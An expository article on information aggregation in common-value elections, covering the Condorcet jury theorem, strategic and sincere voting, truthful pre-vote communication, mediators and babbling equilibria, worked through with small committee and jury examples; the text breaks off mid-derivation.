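# Talking Before a Common-Value Vote: Truthful Reports, Babbling Equilibria and Delegation

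## Common-value elections and what a ballot can convey

A common-value election is a vote among people who all want the same thing and differ only in what they know. A jury wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. The partners in a firm want to make an investment if, and only if, it will pay. Each voter holds some evidence that the others lack, and if they shared all of it they would agree on what to do. Voting is one way to pool that evidence, but a crude one, because a ballot records which side a person chose and not how strong their evidence was.

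Economists and political scientists have studied how much of the voters' evidence a common-value vote recovers, and whether voters do better if they talk first or delegate their ballots to someone who knows more. The subject began in 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, made a statistical case for majority decisions.

### The model

There are two possible states, a and b, and two alternatives, A and B. A is correct in state a, and B is correct in state b. Nobody knows the state, and before any evidence arrives everyone thinks the two equally likely (an "even prior"). Each voter then receives a private signal, a or b, which matches the true state with probability q, called its precision. A signal with precision 0.5 is uninformative, and one with precision 1 reveals the state. An expert is a voter whose signal is more precise than the others', and everyone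 knows everyone's precision. Given the state, the signals are independent, so one voter getting a wrong signal doesn't make another more likely to get one.

Then everyone votes at once for A or B, or abstains. The alternative with more votes wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Each voter gets a payoff of 1 if the winner matches the state and 0 otherwise, so all of them want to maximize the probability that the group is right. *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes* (Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues, 2023) uses this set-up and adds partisans, who want one alternative whatever the state.

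Condorcet's jury theorem applies when all voters have the same precision, above one half, and vote according to their own signals. The majority of an odd number of such voters is right more often than any one of them alone, and the probability that it is right approaches one as the number of voters grows.

Majority accuracy can rise quickly with group size. A majority of three voters with precision 0.6 is right 64.8% of the time, and a majority of thirteen voters with precision 0.8 is right more than 99% of the time, as Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983) point out in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*. But these gains depend heavily on voters judging independently. In another example from the paper, each voter in a large group has precision 0.6 but copies a single opinion leader with probability 0.2. When the leader is right, each voter is right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68,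 so the majority is almost surely right. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is below half, so the majority is almost surely wrong. The majority is therefore right about 60% of the time, the same as the leader.

### Why a rational voter might ignore a signal

Condorcet assumed that people vote sincerely, meaning as their own signal suggests. The modern literature began when Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, asked whether they would. In a Nash equilibrium, no voter can do better by changing only their own strategy. Austen-Smith and Banks found that sincere voting by everyone is not a Nash equilibrium in their model, even though all the voters have the same goal.

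A ballot usually changes nothing. It matters only when the voter is pivotal, meaning that the other ballots are tied or within one vote of a tie. (Under a unanimity rule, a voter is pivotal when everybody else has already voted the same way.) Since the choice of ballot has no consequences in any other case, a rational voter should vote as if the others had split. If the others have evidence, their split is also evidence the voter should take into account. Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Commitee decisions*, explain that in a large group the evidence from this hypothetical tie can outweigh the voter's private information.

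Suppose three voters receive signals that are right 90% of the time in state a but only 60% of the time in state b. A voter who receives signal a and considers only that signal compares its probability in state a (0.9) with its probability in state b (0.4), and concludes that the state is a with probability 69%. But this voter's ballot matters only if the other two, voting sincerely, have split. The probability of a split is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 in state a and 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 in state b. Given a split, the comparison becomes 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.162 against 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.192, so state b is more likely, at 54%, and the voter should vote B despite receiving signal a. With four other voters split two against two, the probability of state b rises to 76%.

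A voter can therefore do better by voting insincerely when everyone else is sincere. But if precision is the same in both states and for all voters, an even split is equally likely in a and in b, so it gives no information about the state, and sincere voting is an equilibrium under an even prior. Acharya and Meirowitz (2017), in *Sincere voting in large elections*, reversed the negative finding for large electorates by adding voters whose signal favors neither alternative. Laslier and Weibull changed the voting rule instead. If the committee follows one ballot drawn at random, each ballot matters with the same probability whatever the others do, so a voter has no reason to vote insincerely. That rule ignores all the other ballots, but they showed that, for equally precise voters, a majority rule with only a slight random element also makes sincere voting the unique equilibrium, and that the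 chance of a mistake still vanishes as the committee grows.

Voters of unequal precision raise a separate difficulty, which would remain even if everyone were perfectly sincere.

### The weight a signal deserves

Suppose one person, with the same goal as the voters, could look at every signal and then decide. The decision that person would make is the efficient outcome, also called first-best, and Bayes' rule gives it directly. Under an even prior, a signal of precision q multiplies the odds in favor of its state by q/(1−q). A signal of precision 0.8 multiplies them by 4, and a signal of precision 0.6 by 1.5. Independent signals multiply together. Take logarithms and the products become sums, so the best decision is a weighted vote in which each signal counts for

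log(q/(1−q)),

and the heavier side wins. This is the signal's optimal weight. Dhillon and colleagues trace the result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, who studied people with identical objectives and different abilities; Grofman and colleagues, who credit several independent discoverers, make it the last of their thirteen theorems. Precision 0.5 earns weight zero, and precision 1 earns infinite weight, since someone who knows the answer should simply decide. The base of the logarithm makes no difference, because only the ratios between weights matter.

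Weighting votes can make a group noticeably more accurate. Grofman and colleagues consider five voters with precisions 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. One of the best two, deciding alone, is right 90% of the time, while an equal vote among all five is right 87.7% of the time. The optimal weights are equivalent to giving each strong voter one ballot and the three weak voters a single ballot, which they cast by majority. The group is then right 92.7% of the time.

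A voter's weight depends only on that voter's own precision, but its effect on the result also depends on the other voters' precisions. In a group with precisions 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the third member outweighs the other two together (0.85 against 0.61) and should decide alone. If the first member's precision rises from 0.55 to 0.65, the first two together outweigh the third (1.02 against 0.85), and a simple majority becomes the best rule.

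Voters cannot express these weights with ordinary ballots, because each can only cast one vote or abstain. In an example from Dhillon and colleagues, four voters have precisions of 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6, which give weights of 1.39, 0.85, 0.62 and 0.41. The efficient rule follows the strongest voter unless the other three all oppose that voter, and it is right 82.1% of the time. If all four vote and a coin toss breaks ties, the group is right 77.0% of the time, less often than the strongest voter would be alone. The best the four can do with ballots is for the weakest to abstain, which makes the majority of the remaining three right 80.7% of the time.

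### A committee of three

A still smaller committee is enough for most questions about talk and delegation. It has an expert with precision 0.8 and two other members, voters 2 and 3, each with precision 0.6. The prior is even.

The expert's weight is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The other two have log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 each, or 0.81 together, so the efficient rule follows the expert even when both of the others disagree. If the expert has signal a and the others both have b, the odds on state a are 4 ÷ (1.5 × 1.5), or 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. Dhillon and colleagues show more generally that one expert among N − 1 equally informed others should decide alone once the expert's signal is worth at least (N + 1)/2 of the others' signals. In a committee of three that means two signals, and this expert's is worth 1.39/0.405, about 3.4. The efficient outcome is therefore right exactly when the expert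 is right, which is 80% of the time.

If all three vote sincerely, the majority is right in two kinds of case:

- the expert is right and at least one of the others is too: 0.8 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.672
- the expert is wrong and both of the others are right: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072

The sum is 0.744, so two people with mediocre evidence, each reporting it faithfully, have made the group less accurate than its best member. The loss of 5.6 percentage points is the probability that they outvote a correct expert, 0.128, minus the probability that they outvote a mistaken one, 0.072.

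This group can nevertheless reach 80% through voting alone. Voters 2 and 3 can abstain, so that only the expert votes. Alternatively, one of them can always vote A and the other always B, so that their ballots cancel and the expert breaks the tie. The probabilities below are the group's chances of being right for each combination of strategies for voters 2 and 3, assuming the expert always votes sincerely.

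| | Voter 3 sincere | Voter 3 abstains | Voter 3 always A | Voter 3 always B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 2 sincere | 74.4% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Voter 2 abstains | 70% | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| Voter 2 always A | 70% | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| Voter 2 always B | 70% | 65% | 80% | 50% |

Pivotal reasoning explains the cells where the two ballots cancel, even though one of the two voters must vote against a signal half the time. Suppose voter 3 always votes B and voter 2 has signal b. If the expert votes B, then B already has two votes and voter 2's ballot doesn't matter. It matters only if the expert votes A, which means the expert has signal a. The odds on state a are then 4 ÷ 1.5, a probability of 73%. Voter 2 should therefore vote A whatever signal they have.

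The two abstainers are in a similar position. If voter 3 stays out and voter 2 votes, voter 2's ballot can affect the outcome only by contradicting the expert and forcing a coin toss, and the expert is right in 73% of their disagreements. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) named the general phenomenon in *The Swing Voter's Curse*. In their example, voters choose between the status quo and a reform whose cost may be high or low. At least one voter knows the cost for certain, and the rest believe with probability 0.9 that it is high, which would make the status quo the better choice. If all the uninformed vote for the status quo, an uninformed ballot can be decisive only when somebody has voted for the reform. Only an informed voter who knows the cost is low would do that, so the uninformed ballot is decisive only when it is wrong. The same problem arises in reverse if the uninformed all vote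 for the reform. Abstaining leaves the choice to people who know, and an uninformed voter who is indifferent between the two options strictly prefers it to either vote, even though voting is free. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder for an oil lease learns, by winning, that everyone else thought it worth less. Bahar Leventoglu later discovered an error in the proof, and Fey and Kim (2000) supplied a correct one in a comment on *The Swing Voter's Curse*.

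Few real voters are either perfectly informed or completely uninformed, so McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, let precision vary continuously between 0.5 and 1. Many voters with some evidence still abstain in deference to better-informed ones. But even in very large electorates, people of quite modest precision still vote, and turnout in simple examples settles at 50 to 60 percent. McMurray found that this level of participation is optimal. The remaining inefficiency arises because all votes count equally, even though the signals behind them differ in precision.

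### The best way to vote is always an equilibrium

After Austen-Smith and Banks, it was unclear whether Condorcet's optimism could be justified when voters are rational. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, showed that it could. When values are common, every voter has the same payoff, the probability that the group is right. Some strategy profile, meaning one strategy for each voter, maximizes this probability. If any voter could gain by changing strategy alone, the new profile would give the group a higher probability of being right, which is impossible. The best profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

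Hence if sincere voting makes a majority more accurate than its members, some equilibrium does at least as well, whether or not sincere voting is itself an equilibrium. Austen-Smith and Banks's result that sincere voting can fail to be an equilibrium therefore does not imply that rational voters must do worse than naive ones.

The argument requires that voters share the same payoff and that a best strategy profile exists, which is guaranteed when each voter has finitely many strategies. It applies to a committee of three as well as to a nation, and voters' signals need not be equally precise.

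It leaves open how the voters would find that profile. Four cells in the table are Nash equilibria. Three reach 80%, and the fourth is the corner, where everyone is sincere and the group is right 74.4% of the time. The corner is an equilibrium because every other entry in its row and column is 70%. Dhillon and colleagues prove that in an environment as symmetrical as this one it is enough to check changes to strategies that treat the two states alike, which here means checking abstention. Voter 2 may understand that the committee would do better if voters 2 and 3 both abstained, but abstaining alone lowers the group's accuracy by 4.4 points, so the two would have to change together.

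It is also not obvious which strategies they should switch to. If voter 2 abstains, expecting voter 3 to abstain too, but voter 3 always votes A, expecting voter 2 to always vote B, the group is right 65% of the time. If each tries to balance the other and both pick A, then A always wins and the group does no better than a coin toss. Dhillon and colleagues note that there are worse equilibria too. If all three voters always vote A, nobody can change the result alone, so nobody has a reason to do anything else.

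Game theorists can rule out some of these equilibria by excluding weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if another one never does worse, whatever the other voters do, and sometimes does better. For the expert, every alternative to sincere voting is weakly dominated. Whatever the other two do, their combined evidence can shift the odds by a factor of at most 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, while the expert's own signal shifts them by a factor of 4, so a sincere ballot is right whenever the expert's vote affects the outcome. Always voting A is therefore weakly dominated for the expert, which is a good reason to set the all-A equilibrium aside.

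The filter eliminates no strategies for voters 2 and 3. The only best reply to a sincere colleague is to be sincere, to one who abstains is to abstain, and to one who always votes B is to always vote A. Each of the four strategies is the only best reply to some belief about the colleague, so none is weakly dominated.

Talking before the vote might solve the problem. The three could agree on who abstains, or announce their signals and let everyone weigh them. Economists call such messages cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't lower the sender's payoff, they bind nobody, and nobody can check whether they are true.

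## How truthful reports before the vote produce the efficient outcome

Adding a round of cheap talk to the committee of three gives a game with four steps. Each member receives a signal. All three announce their signals publicly, at the same moment. Each member combines the announcements by Bayes' rule, and then they vote. Suppose that everyone reports truthfully, believes the others, and votes for whichever alternative the pooled evidence favors. The reports can then fall into three patterns:

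| Reports of voters 2 and 3 | How often | Odds that the expert is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree with the expert | 32% | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| One agrees, one disagrees | 48% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Both disagree | 20% | 16 to 9 | 64% |

In every row all three members vote with the expert, so the committee is right 80% of the time, which is the efficient outcome. Talk changes the result only in the bottom row. There, without talk, voters 2 and 3 vote sincerely, outvote the expert, and are right 36% of the time. With talk, they vote with the expert and are right 64% of the time. This improvement accounts for the committee's whole gain over sincere voting without talk, which is right 74.4% of the time across all rows.

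### Why nobody gains by lying

We can check that this behavior is an equilibrium by working backward from the vote. After truthful reports, the three members have the same evidence and the same goal, so they want the same alternative. If the other two vote for it, the third ballot changes nothing. A member who isn't sure how the others will vote should still vote for it. The pivotal reasoning that caused trouble for sincere voting no longer applies, because every signal is already public and a tie among the other voters adds no information.

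If every member reports honestly, the group picks the alternative that is likelier given all the signals. If one member lies, the group weighs a false signal and either makes the same choice or switches to the less likely alternative. This is true whatever signals the others received, so lying can't help on average.

A member could also try a more elaborate plan, such as lying and then voting against the group. McLennan's argument shows that none of these plans can improve on truthful reporting. Whatever one member does, the result is some rule that turns signals into decisions, perhaps with a coin toss, and no such rule beats the efficient outcome. *Communication and Voting with Double-Sided Information* (Doraszelski, Gerardi and Squintani, 2001) explains that people with identical preferences reveal what they know because it helps the group decide.

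In the committee of three, only the expert loses by lying. A false report from the expert would cut the group's chance of being right from 80% to 20%, while the reports of voters 2 and 3 never change the decision, so they are indifferent between truth and falsehood. In the committee of four from the previous section, with precisions of 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6, even the weakest member has a reason to be honest. That member's report changes the decision when the second and third members both disagree with the strongest. If the weakest agrees with those two, the group should overrule the strongest member, and will be right 62% of the time. A false report would make the group follow the strongest member and be right only 38% of the time.

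Truthful reports also raise that committee's result from 80.7%, the best it could achieve by voting alone, to the efficient 82.1%.

### What a report has to contain

So far the listeners have known who sent each report. Suppose instead that the three members write "a" or "b" on unsigned slips, and a clerk announces two for a and one for b. If voter 2 or voter 3 wrote the b slip, the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of state a. If the expert wrote it, the odds are 16 to 9 in favor of state b.

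Voter 2 has signal a and knows that one of the other two slips is a and the other is b, but not which is the expert's. The two slips cancel, so voter 2 still thinks a is 60% likely. If voter 3 also has signal a, voter 3 reasons the same way, and together they outvote the expert. If every member votes for the alternative they now think more likely, the committee is right 74.4% of the time, no better than with sincere voting and no talk. Voters 2 and 3 could still avoid this by abstaining, but they could have done that without the slips.

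Signed reports solve the problem if everyone knows everyone's precision, as the model assumes. If precision is private, each report has to include it, as in "a, and I'm right four times out of five." Reports can still be anonymous, because optimal weights add up. Each member could submit a weight, positive for a and negative for b, and the clerk could publish only the total. With the expert at +1.39 and the other two members at −0.41 each, the total is about +0.58. Because the total is positive, the group should choose A, and exponentiating it gives the odds of 16 to 9 in favor of A.

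An unsigned count is a natural format for communication before a vote. In the example Dhillon and colleagues give, each voter sends a binary message and the distribution of messages is then published. They are concerned with how partisans would affect such a count, but even when every voter is honest, it does not show how strong the evidence is.

A report with only two options can also hide whether pieces of evidence are consistent. *Consistency and Communication in Committees* (Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement, 2013) considers juries in which a defendant may be guilty in more than one way. Suppose the defendant is equally likely at the start to be innocent, to have committed the crime on Monday, or to have committed it on Tuesday. Each juror's signal is right half the time and otherwise points to one of the two wrong answers at random. Three signals for Tuesday make guilt 90% likely. Two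 for Tuesday and one for Monday make it 86% likely, because the dates can't both be true. A straw poll on guilt would be three to nothing in both cases.

### Jurors who need different amounts of proof

Jurors can all want a correct verdict and still disagree about how much proof a conviction needs. The standard jury model gives each juror a threshold of reasonable doubt, d, between 0 and 1. The juror's loss is d from convicting an innocent defendant, 1 − d from acquitting a guilty one, and zero from a correct verdict. If the probability of guilt is g, the expected loss is d(1 − g) from conviction and (1 − d)g from acquittal, so the juror prefers conviction when g is greater than d. Voters with common values have the same threshold, which is one half under the payoffs used so far because those payoffs treat both mistakes as equally bad.

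Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added a straw poll before the jury's vote and asked when jurors would answer it truthfully. He was replying to Feddersen and Pesendorfer, who had argued that strategic jurors convict the innocent and acquit the guilty more often under unanimity than under many other rules. Coughlan showed that truthful answers followed by sincere votes are an equilibrium if and only if the jurors' thresholds are close enough. In a later version of their paper, Deimen and colleagues state the exact condition, which is that all jurors must favor the same verdict given any possible combination of signals. The only exception is when so many jurors favor one verdict regardless of the evidence that no report could affect the result.

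Jurors' thresholds are close enough for truthful reporting when no possible probability of guilt, given all the signals, lies between them. Take four jurors with an even prior and signals of precision 3/4. If zero, one, two, three or four of the signals indicate guilt, the probability of guilt is 1/82, 1/10, 1/2, 9/10 or 81/82, respectively. Jurors with thresholds of 0.55 and 0.85 both want at least three guilty signals before they convict, so they can pool their evidence honestly. Jurors with thresholds of 0.45 and 0.55 disagree whenever the signals split two against two, even though their thresholds are much closer.

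One such disagreement is enough to give a juror a reason to lie. Gerardi and Yariv (2006) use a jury like this one in *Deliberative Voting*, where jurors 1 and 2 have thresholds of 2/5 and jurors 3 and 4 have thresholds of 3/5. Suppose that conviction takes three votes. After honest reports, the two stricter jurors can block any conviction based on fewer than three guilty signals. If juror 1 receives an innocent signal, their report affects the verdict only when exactly two of the other three jurors report guilt. The signals are then evenly split, so the probability of guilt is 1/2 and juror 1 wants to convict. Juror 1 therefore lies, because an honest report leads to acquittal and a false one to conviction.

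Deimen and colleagues found that richer evidence can restore honesty. In one of their examples, three jurors each receive a signal, and two votes convict. Two cautious jurors want to convict only if all three signals indicate guilt on the same day, while the third would also convict if they all indicated guilt but on different days. Suppose this third juror has a Monday signal. If the others both have Tuesday signals, falsely reporting Tuesday secures the conviction this juror wants. But if the others both have Monday signals, the same lie prevents a conviction that all three want. The juror thinks two more Monday signals are likelier than two Tuesday signals, and so tells the truth, even though the three might disagree after pooling everything they know.

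### Every rule short of unanimity allows the same outcomes

Coughlan studied one form of talk, while Gerardi and Yariv allowed any form. They define a cheap-talk extension of a vote as any game in which the jurors learn their private information, exchange messages, and then vote. The messages may be public or private and may take any number of rounds, but payoffs depend only on the verdict and the jurors' information, which can include their thresholds as well as their evidence.

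An outcome, for Gerardi and Yariv, is a complete list of the probabilities of conviction, one for each combination of private information the jurors might have. They compare voting rules by the set of outcomes that jurors can reach in equilibrium with some form of talk. (Their concept is sequential equilibrium, which also requires each juror's choices to be optimal at every later stage of the game, given consistent beliefs about what has happened.)

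With n jurors, let r be the number of votes needed to convict. Gerardi and Yariv prove that every rule from r = 2 to r = n − 1 has the same set of equilibrium outcomes. The two unanimity rules, r = n (everyone must agree to convict) and r = 1 (everyone must agree to acquit), can produce only outcomes in that set, and sometimes not all of them.

Their example of a four-member jury shows the difference that talk makes. In one outcome, the jury convicts exactly when at least two of the first three jurors have guilty signals.

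Without talk, the jury can reach this outcome if two votes are enough to convict. The first three jurors vote according to their signals and juror 4 always votes to acquit. A ballot from one of the first three matters only when the other two disagree. Guilt then has probability 3/4 if the juror's own signal is guilty and 1/4 if it isn't, and every juror's threshold lies between the two. Juror 4's ballot matters only when exactly one of the first three has a guilty signal, in which case the probability of guilt is at most 1/2, below juror 4's threshold of 3/5.

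If conviction takes three votes, the same outcome would require juror 4 always to vote for conviction. That vote decides the verdict when exactly two of the first three jurors have guilty signals. If juror 4's own signal is innocent, the probability of guilt is then 1/2 and juror 4 prefers to acquit, so the jurors cannot reach that outcome.

Now suppose the jurors can communicate through an impartial mediator. They report their signals privately to the mediator, who recommends the same vote to all four. The mediator recommends conviction if at least two of the first three jurors reported guilt, and acquittal otherwise. After a recommendation to convict, juror 4 thinks guilt is 64% or 94% likely, depending on juror 4's own signal. After a recommendation to acquit, the figures are 6% and 36%. The 60% threshold lies between the two pairs, so juror 4 always wants to follow the recommendation,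 and the jury reaches the recommended outcome whether conviction requires two votes or three. The jurors never disagree because the mediator ignores juror 4's signal, and the remaining three signals can't split evenly.

The general proof uses the same device. Any outcome that jurors can reach through some conversation, they can also reach by reporting truthfully to a mediator and obeying the mediator's recommendations. (This is the revelation principle, a standard result in game theory.) Take such an outcome and change only the recommendations, so that the mediator always tells everyone to vote for the verdict that the original recommendations would have produced. If the rule is not one of the two unanimity rules, a single disobedient juror can't change a unanimous vote, so nobody has a reason to disobey. Whether jurors have a reason to lie to the mediator depends only on how reports affect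 the verdict. Write γ(s) for the probability of conviction when the jurors report the combination s. Truthful reporting then requires, for each juror i, each true signal sᵢ and each false report sᵢ′, that

Σ p(s₋ᵢ | sᵢ) × [γ(s₋ᵢ, sᵢ) − γ(s₋ᵢ, sᵢ′)] × [uᵢ(C, s) − uᵢ(A, s)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the other jurors might know (s₋ᵢ), and uᵢ(C, s) and uᵢ(A, s) are juror i's payoffs from conviction and acquittal. In words, a lie must not, on average, push the verdict in the direction the juror wants. The number r doesn't appear in this condition, which is why all the rules in between have the same outcomes.

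If conviction requires a unanimous vote, a juror whom the mediator tells to convict can block the conviction alone, and will do so unless conviction looks better than acquittal given the recommendation. This additional condition rules out some outcomes, but not the efficient outcome under common values, because everyone wants the recommended verdict. Voters with a shared goal can therefore reach the efficient outcome under any of these rules.

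### Doing without the mediator

Few committees have an impartial mediator, and Gerardi and Yariv show that for non-unanimous rules one round of public announcements can replace the mediator. All the jurors announce their private information, and two of them also announce a number picked at random between 0 and 1. Everyone adds the two numbers, subtracts 1 if the sum exceeds 1, and votes to convict if the result is at most γ(s), the agreed probability of conviction. If the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, for example, the result is 0.3, and the jury convicts if γ(s) is 0.3 or more. Neither of the two can rig this lottery, because whatever number one of them announces, the other's random number makes the result equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

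The lottery is needed only for outcomes that involve chance. Under common values the pooled evidence normally determines the decision, so Gerardi and Yariv's procedure reduces to the game at the start of this section, in which voters announce their signals and then all vote the same way.

They also extend the theorem to choices among more than two alternatives, for every voting system in which no single voter can block an alternative in all circumstances. With at least four voters, that includes plurality voting, in which the alternative with the most first choices wins, and the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a voter's ranking. If voters can talk freely, these systems have the same equilibrium outcomes.

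### Votes that nobody would want to cast

The proof relies on jurors whose individual votes cannot change the outcome, so they lose nothing by voting for a verdict they dislike. *Putting Your Ballot Where Your Mouth Is* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example with four voters. Two always prefer A, and the other two may prefer either A or C. When the other two both want C, the mediator tells all four to vote for C, and the two supporters of A comply because neither can prevent C alone. But voting for C is a weakly dominated strategy for them.

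Excluding weakly dominated votes can make the equivalence between voting rules disappear. Gerardi and Yariv describe a jury of twelve with no private information, in which nine members want to acquit and three want to convict. If weakly dominated votes are allowed, either verdict is possible in equilibrium under every rule that requires from two to eleven votes to convict. If they are excluded, the jury convicts when the rule requires three or fewer votes and acquits otherwise.

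Gerardi and Yariv respond that real jurors are seldom so fixed in their views, and they prove that the equivalence survives without weakly dominated strategies under two assumptions:

- For each juror and each verdict, the others could have information that would make the juror prefer that verdict, whatever the juror's own information.
- Each juror's own information matters, in the sense that any two different signals would lead the juror to prefer different verdicts in some situation.

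These requirements are weak in the standard model. With twelve jurors, signals of precision 2/3 and an even prior, they hold if every threshold lies between about 0.001 and 0.999. The proof adds messages that nobody sends in equilibrium. If the other jurors did send them, a juror's vote or report could become decisive, and disobeying or lying would then be strictly worse than obeying and reporting honestly. No other strategy therefore weakly dominates the honest and obedient one.

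The committee of three doesn't satisfy the assumptions, because nothing voters 2 and 3 could know would make the expert change sides. But Gerardi and Yariv's worry about unwanted votes doesn't arise there, because after truthful reports all three members vote for the alternative they prefer.

### A set of outcomes is not a prediction

The theorem describes which outcomes are possible in equilibrium, and there are many. An outcome in which the jury always acquits satisfies the condition for truthful reporting because γ is the same whatever anyone reports, so the first bracket is zero and nobody can gain by lying. In the committee of three, the possible outcomes therefore include always choosing A, which is right half the time. They also include the sincere majority vote, which is right 74.4% of the time and is what happens if the members talk and then ignore what they heard. The efficient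 outcome, which is right 80% of the time, is also possible.

Juries with different voting rules may also reach different verdicts even when the rules have the same set of equilibrium outcomes, because each jury might settle on a different equilibrium. Gerardi and Yariv warn that voting rules can lead to different results once the form of the discussion is fixed. They conclude that when jurors can talk, a jury's designer faces a problem of equilibrium selection, in which the voting rule matters less than getting jurors to play the desired equilibrium.

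## Why ignoring every message is always an equilibrium, and what it costs

Suppose the three committee members each toss a coin to decide whether to announce "a" or "b", and then vote as if nobody had spoken. No member can gain by acting differently, so this is also an equilibrium, called a babbling equilibrium. The glossary of *Signaling Games* (2007) defines the term as any equilibrium in which the sender's strategy doesn't depend on what the sender knows and the receiver's strategy doesn't depend on the message.

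### The proof

Let V be any equilibrium of the vote without talk. (One always exists when the committee has finitely many strategies, and under common values this also follows from McLennan's theorem.) Now suppose there is a round of messages before the vote. Every voter picks a message at random, with the same probabilities whatever their signal, and then votes as in V, whatever messages they heard.

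1. The messages carry no information. A member sends "a" with probability 1/2 in state a and with probability 1/2 in state b, so hearing "a" multiplies the odds by 1.
2. Ignoring the messages is therefore optimal. Each voter believes what they believed before the talk and expects the others to vote as in V. Since V is an equilibrium, voting as in V is a best reply.
3. Any message is optimal. Nobody's vote depends on the messages, so every message leads to the same result, and the sender may as well choose one by tossing a coin. That is the behavior that step 1 assumed.

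A voter also can't gain by changing both message and vote. The message doesn't affect anyone else's vote, and V already rules out a gain from changing one's own. Because the voters use all the available messages, no message is unexpected, and the proof doesn't have to specify what listeners would infer from one that was.

Step 3 depends on the messages being cheap talk. The proof also needs V to exist, and in an infinite game it may not. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, mention Seidmann's example of a game that has no equilibrium without talk and only one with it, in which the talk is meaningful. They don't think the example undermines the general point, and the problem can't arise in a finite committee.

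The proof does not require a conflict of interest. In an example of Farrell and Rabin's, a firm must give an applicant, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and the firm thinks the two equally likely. If her ability is high, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and 1 to the firm. If it is low, the undemanding job is worth 1 to her and 3 to the firm. A job that does not match her ability is worth nothing to either. If she tells the truth and the firm believes her, she gets 1.5 on average and the firm gets 2. If the firm ignores her, its best choice is always to offer the undemanding job, and she then gets 0.5 on average and the firm gets 1.5. Both are worse off, but neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Farrell and Rabin call this equilibrium absurd for people who share a language, though they accept that it is consistent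 with rationality.

### Crawford and Sobel's intervals

The idea goes back to *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), in which a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver chooses an action that affects them both. In the standard example, the sender knows a number t, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to equal t, the sender wants it to equal t + b, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and their ideal. The size of b measures the conflict between them.

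Crawford and Sobel showed that equilibrium messages always take the same form. The sender divides the range into intervals and reveals only which of them contains t. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, restates the result: there is some largest number N\* of intervals, and an equilibrium exists for every number from 1 up to N\*. With one interval the sender reveals nothing, which is babbling. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original existence proof and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

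Suppose b = 0.1 and two intervals meet at t. The receiver answers each message with the midpoint of its interval, so the replies are t/2 and (1 + t)/2. In equilibrium, a sender at the boundary must like both replies equally, so this sender's ideal, t + 0.1, must lie halfway between them. This gives t = 0.3, with replies of 0.15 and 0.65. By the same reasoning, each interval must be 4b, or 0.4, longer than the one before it, so three intervals don't fit. The receiver's average squared error is 0.031 with two intervals and 0.083 with babbling. The sender gains as much from the extra information as the receiver does.

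The two-interval equilibrium is partly informative because the receiver learns something about t but not its value. As b shrinks, equilibria with more intervals appear and the best one improves. The babbling equilibrium doesn't change, even at b = 0, where the sender and receiver share the same goals, as voters with common values do. Shared goals therefore allow good communication but don't guarantee it. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) point out that some games, such as those in which one side's gain is the other's loss, have only uninformative equilibria.

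### What babbling costs depends on the vote that follows

The proof works for any V, so each equilibrium of the vote without talk has a corresponding babbling equilibrium. Adding talk therefore never removes an equilibrium outcome, since voters can ignore the messages and vote as they would have without them.

The loss from babbling therefore depends on which V the voters play. It is the difference between the accuracy of the efficient outcome and the accuracy of that V, and it can be zero. Suppose three voters have signals of precision 0.7 and an even prior, and decide by majority rule. They should give their signals equal weight, and a sincere majority vote already does so. It is right 78.4% of the time, as often as someone who could see all three signals.

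When the members of the committee with one expert babble, the committee forgoes 5.6 points if everyone then votes sincerely but nothing if voters 2 and 3 abstain, even though the messages are equally useless in both cases.

### Three jurors who must agree to convict

Babbling necessarily leads to worse decisions on average when no way of voting without communication can reproduce the efficient decision. One example is a jury made up of the same three voters with precision 0.7. The defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, the jurors consider a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and the jury convicts only if all three vote to convict.

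Someone who saw all three signals would convict if at least two were guilty. That verdict would be correct with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. Jurors who report their signals honestly can reach the same accuracy, even under a unanimity rule.

If the jurors babble and then vote sincerely, they convict 34.3% of guilty defendants and 2.7% of innocent ones. They are right 65.8% of the time, less often than one juror deciding alone. Sincere voting after babbling is also not an equilibrium. A juror's ballot matters only when the other two have voted to convict, which under sincere voting means that both have guilty signals. If the juror's own signal is innocent, there are two guilty signals against one innocent signal, so the probability of guilt is 70% and the juror should vote to convict.

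If all three always reasoned that way, they would convict everybody, and a colleague's vote to convict would no longer be evidence of anything. The symmetric equilibrium lies in between. Jurors with guilty signals always vote to convict, and jurors with innocent signals do so with some probability s. A guilty defendant then gets each juror's vote to convict with probability 0.7 + 0.3s, and an innocent one with probability 0.3 + 0.7s. A juror with an innocent signal will randomize only if the two verdicts look equally good when the other two have voted to convict:

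0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3s)² = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7s)²

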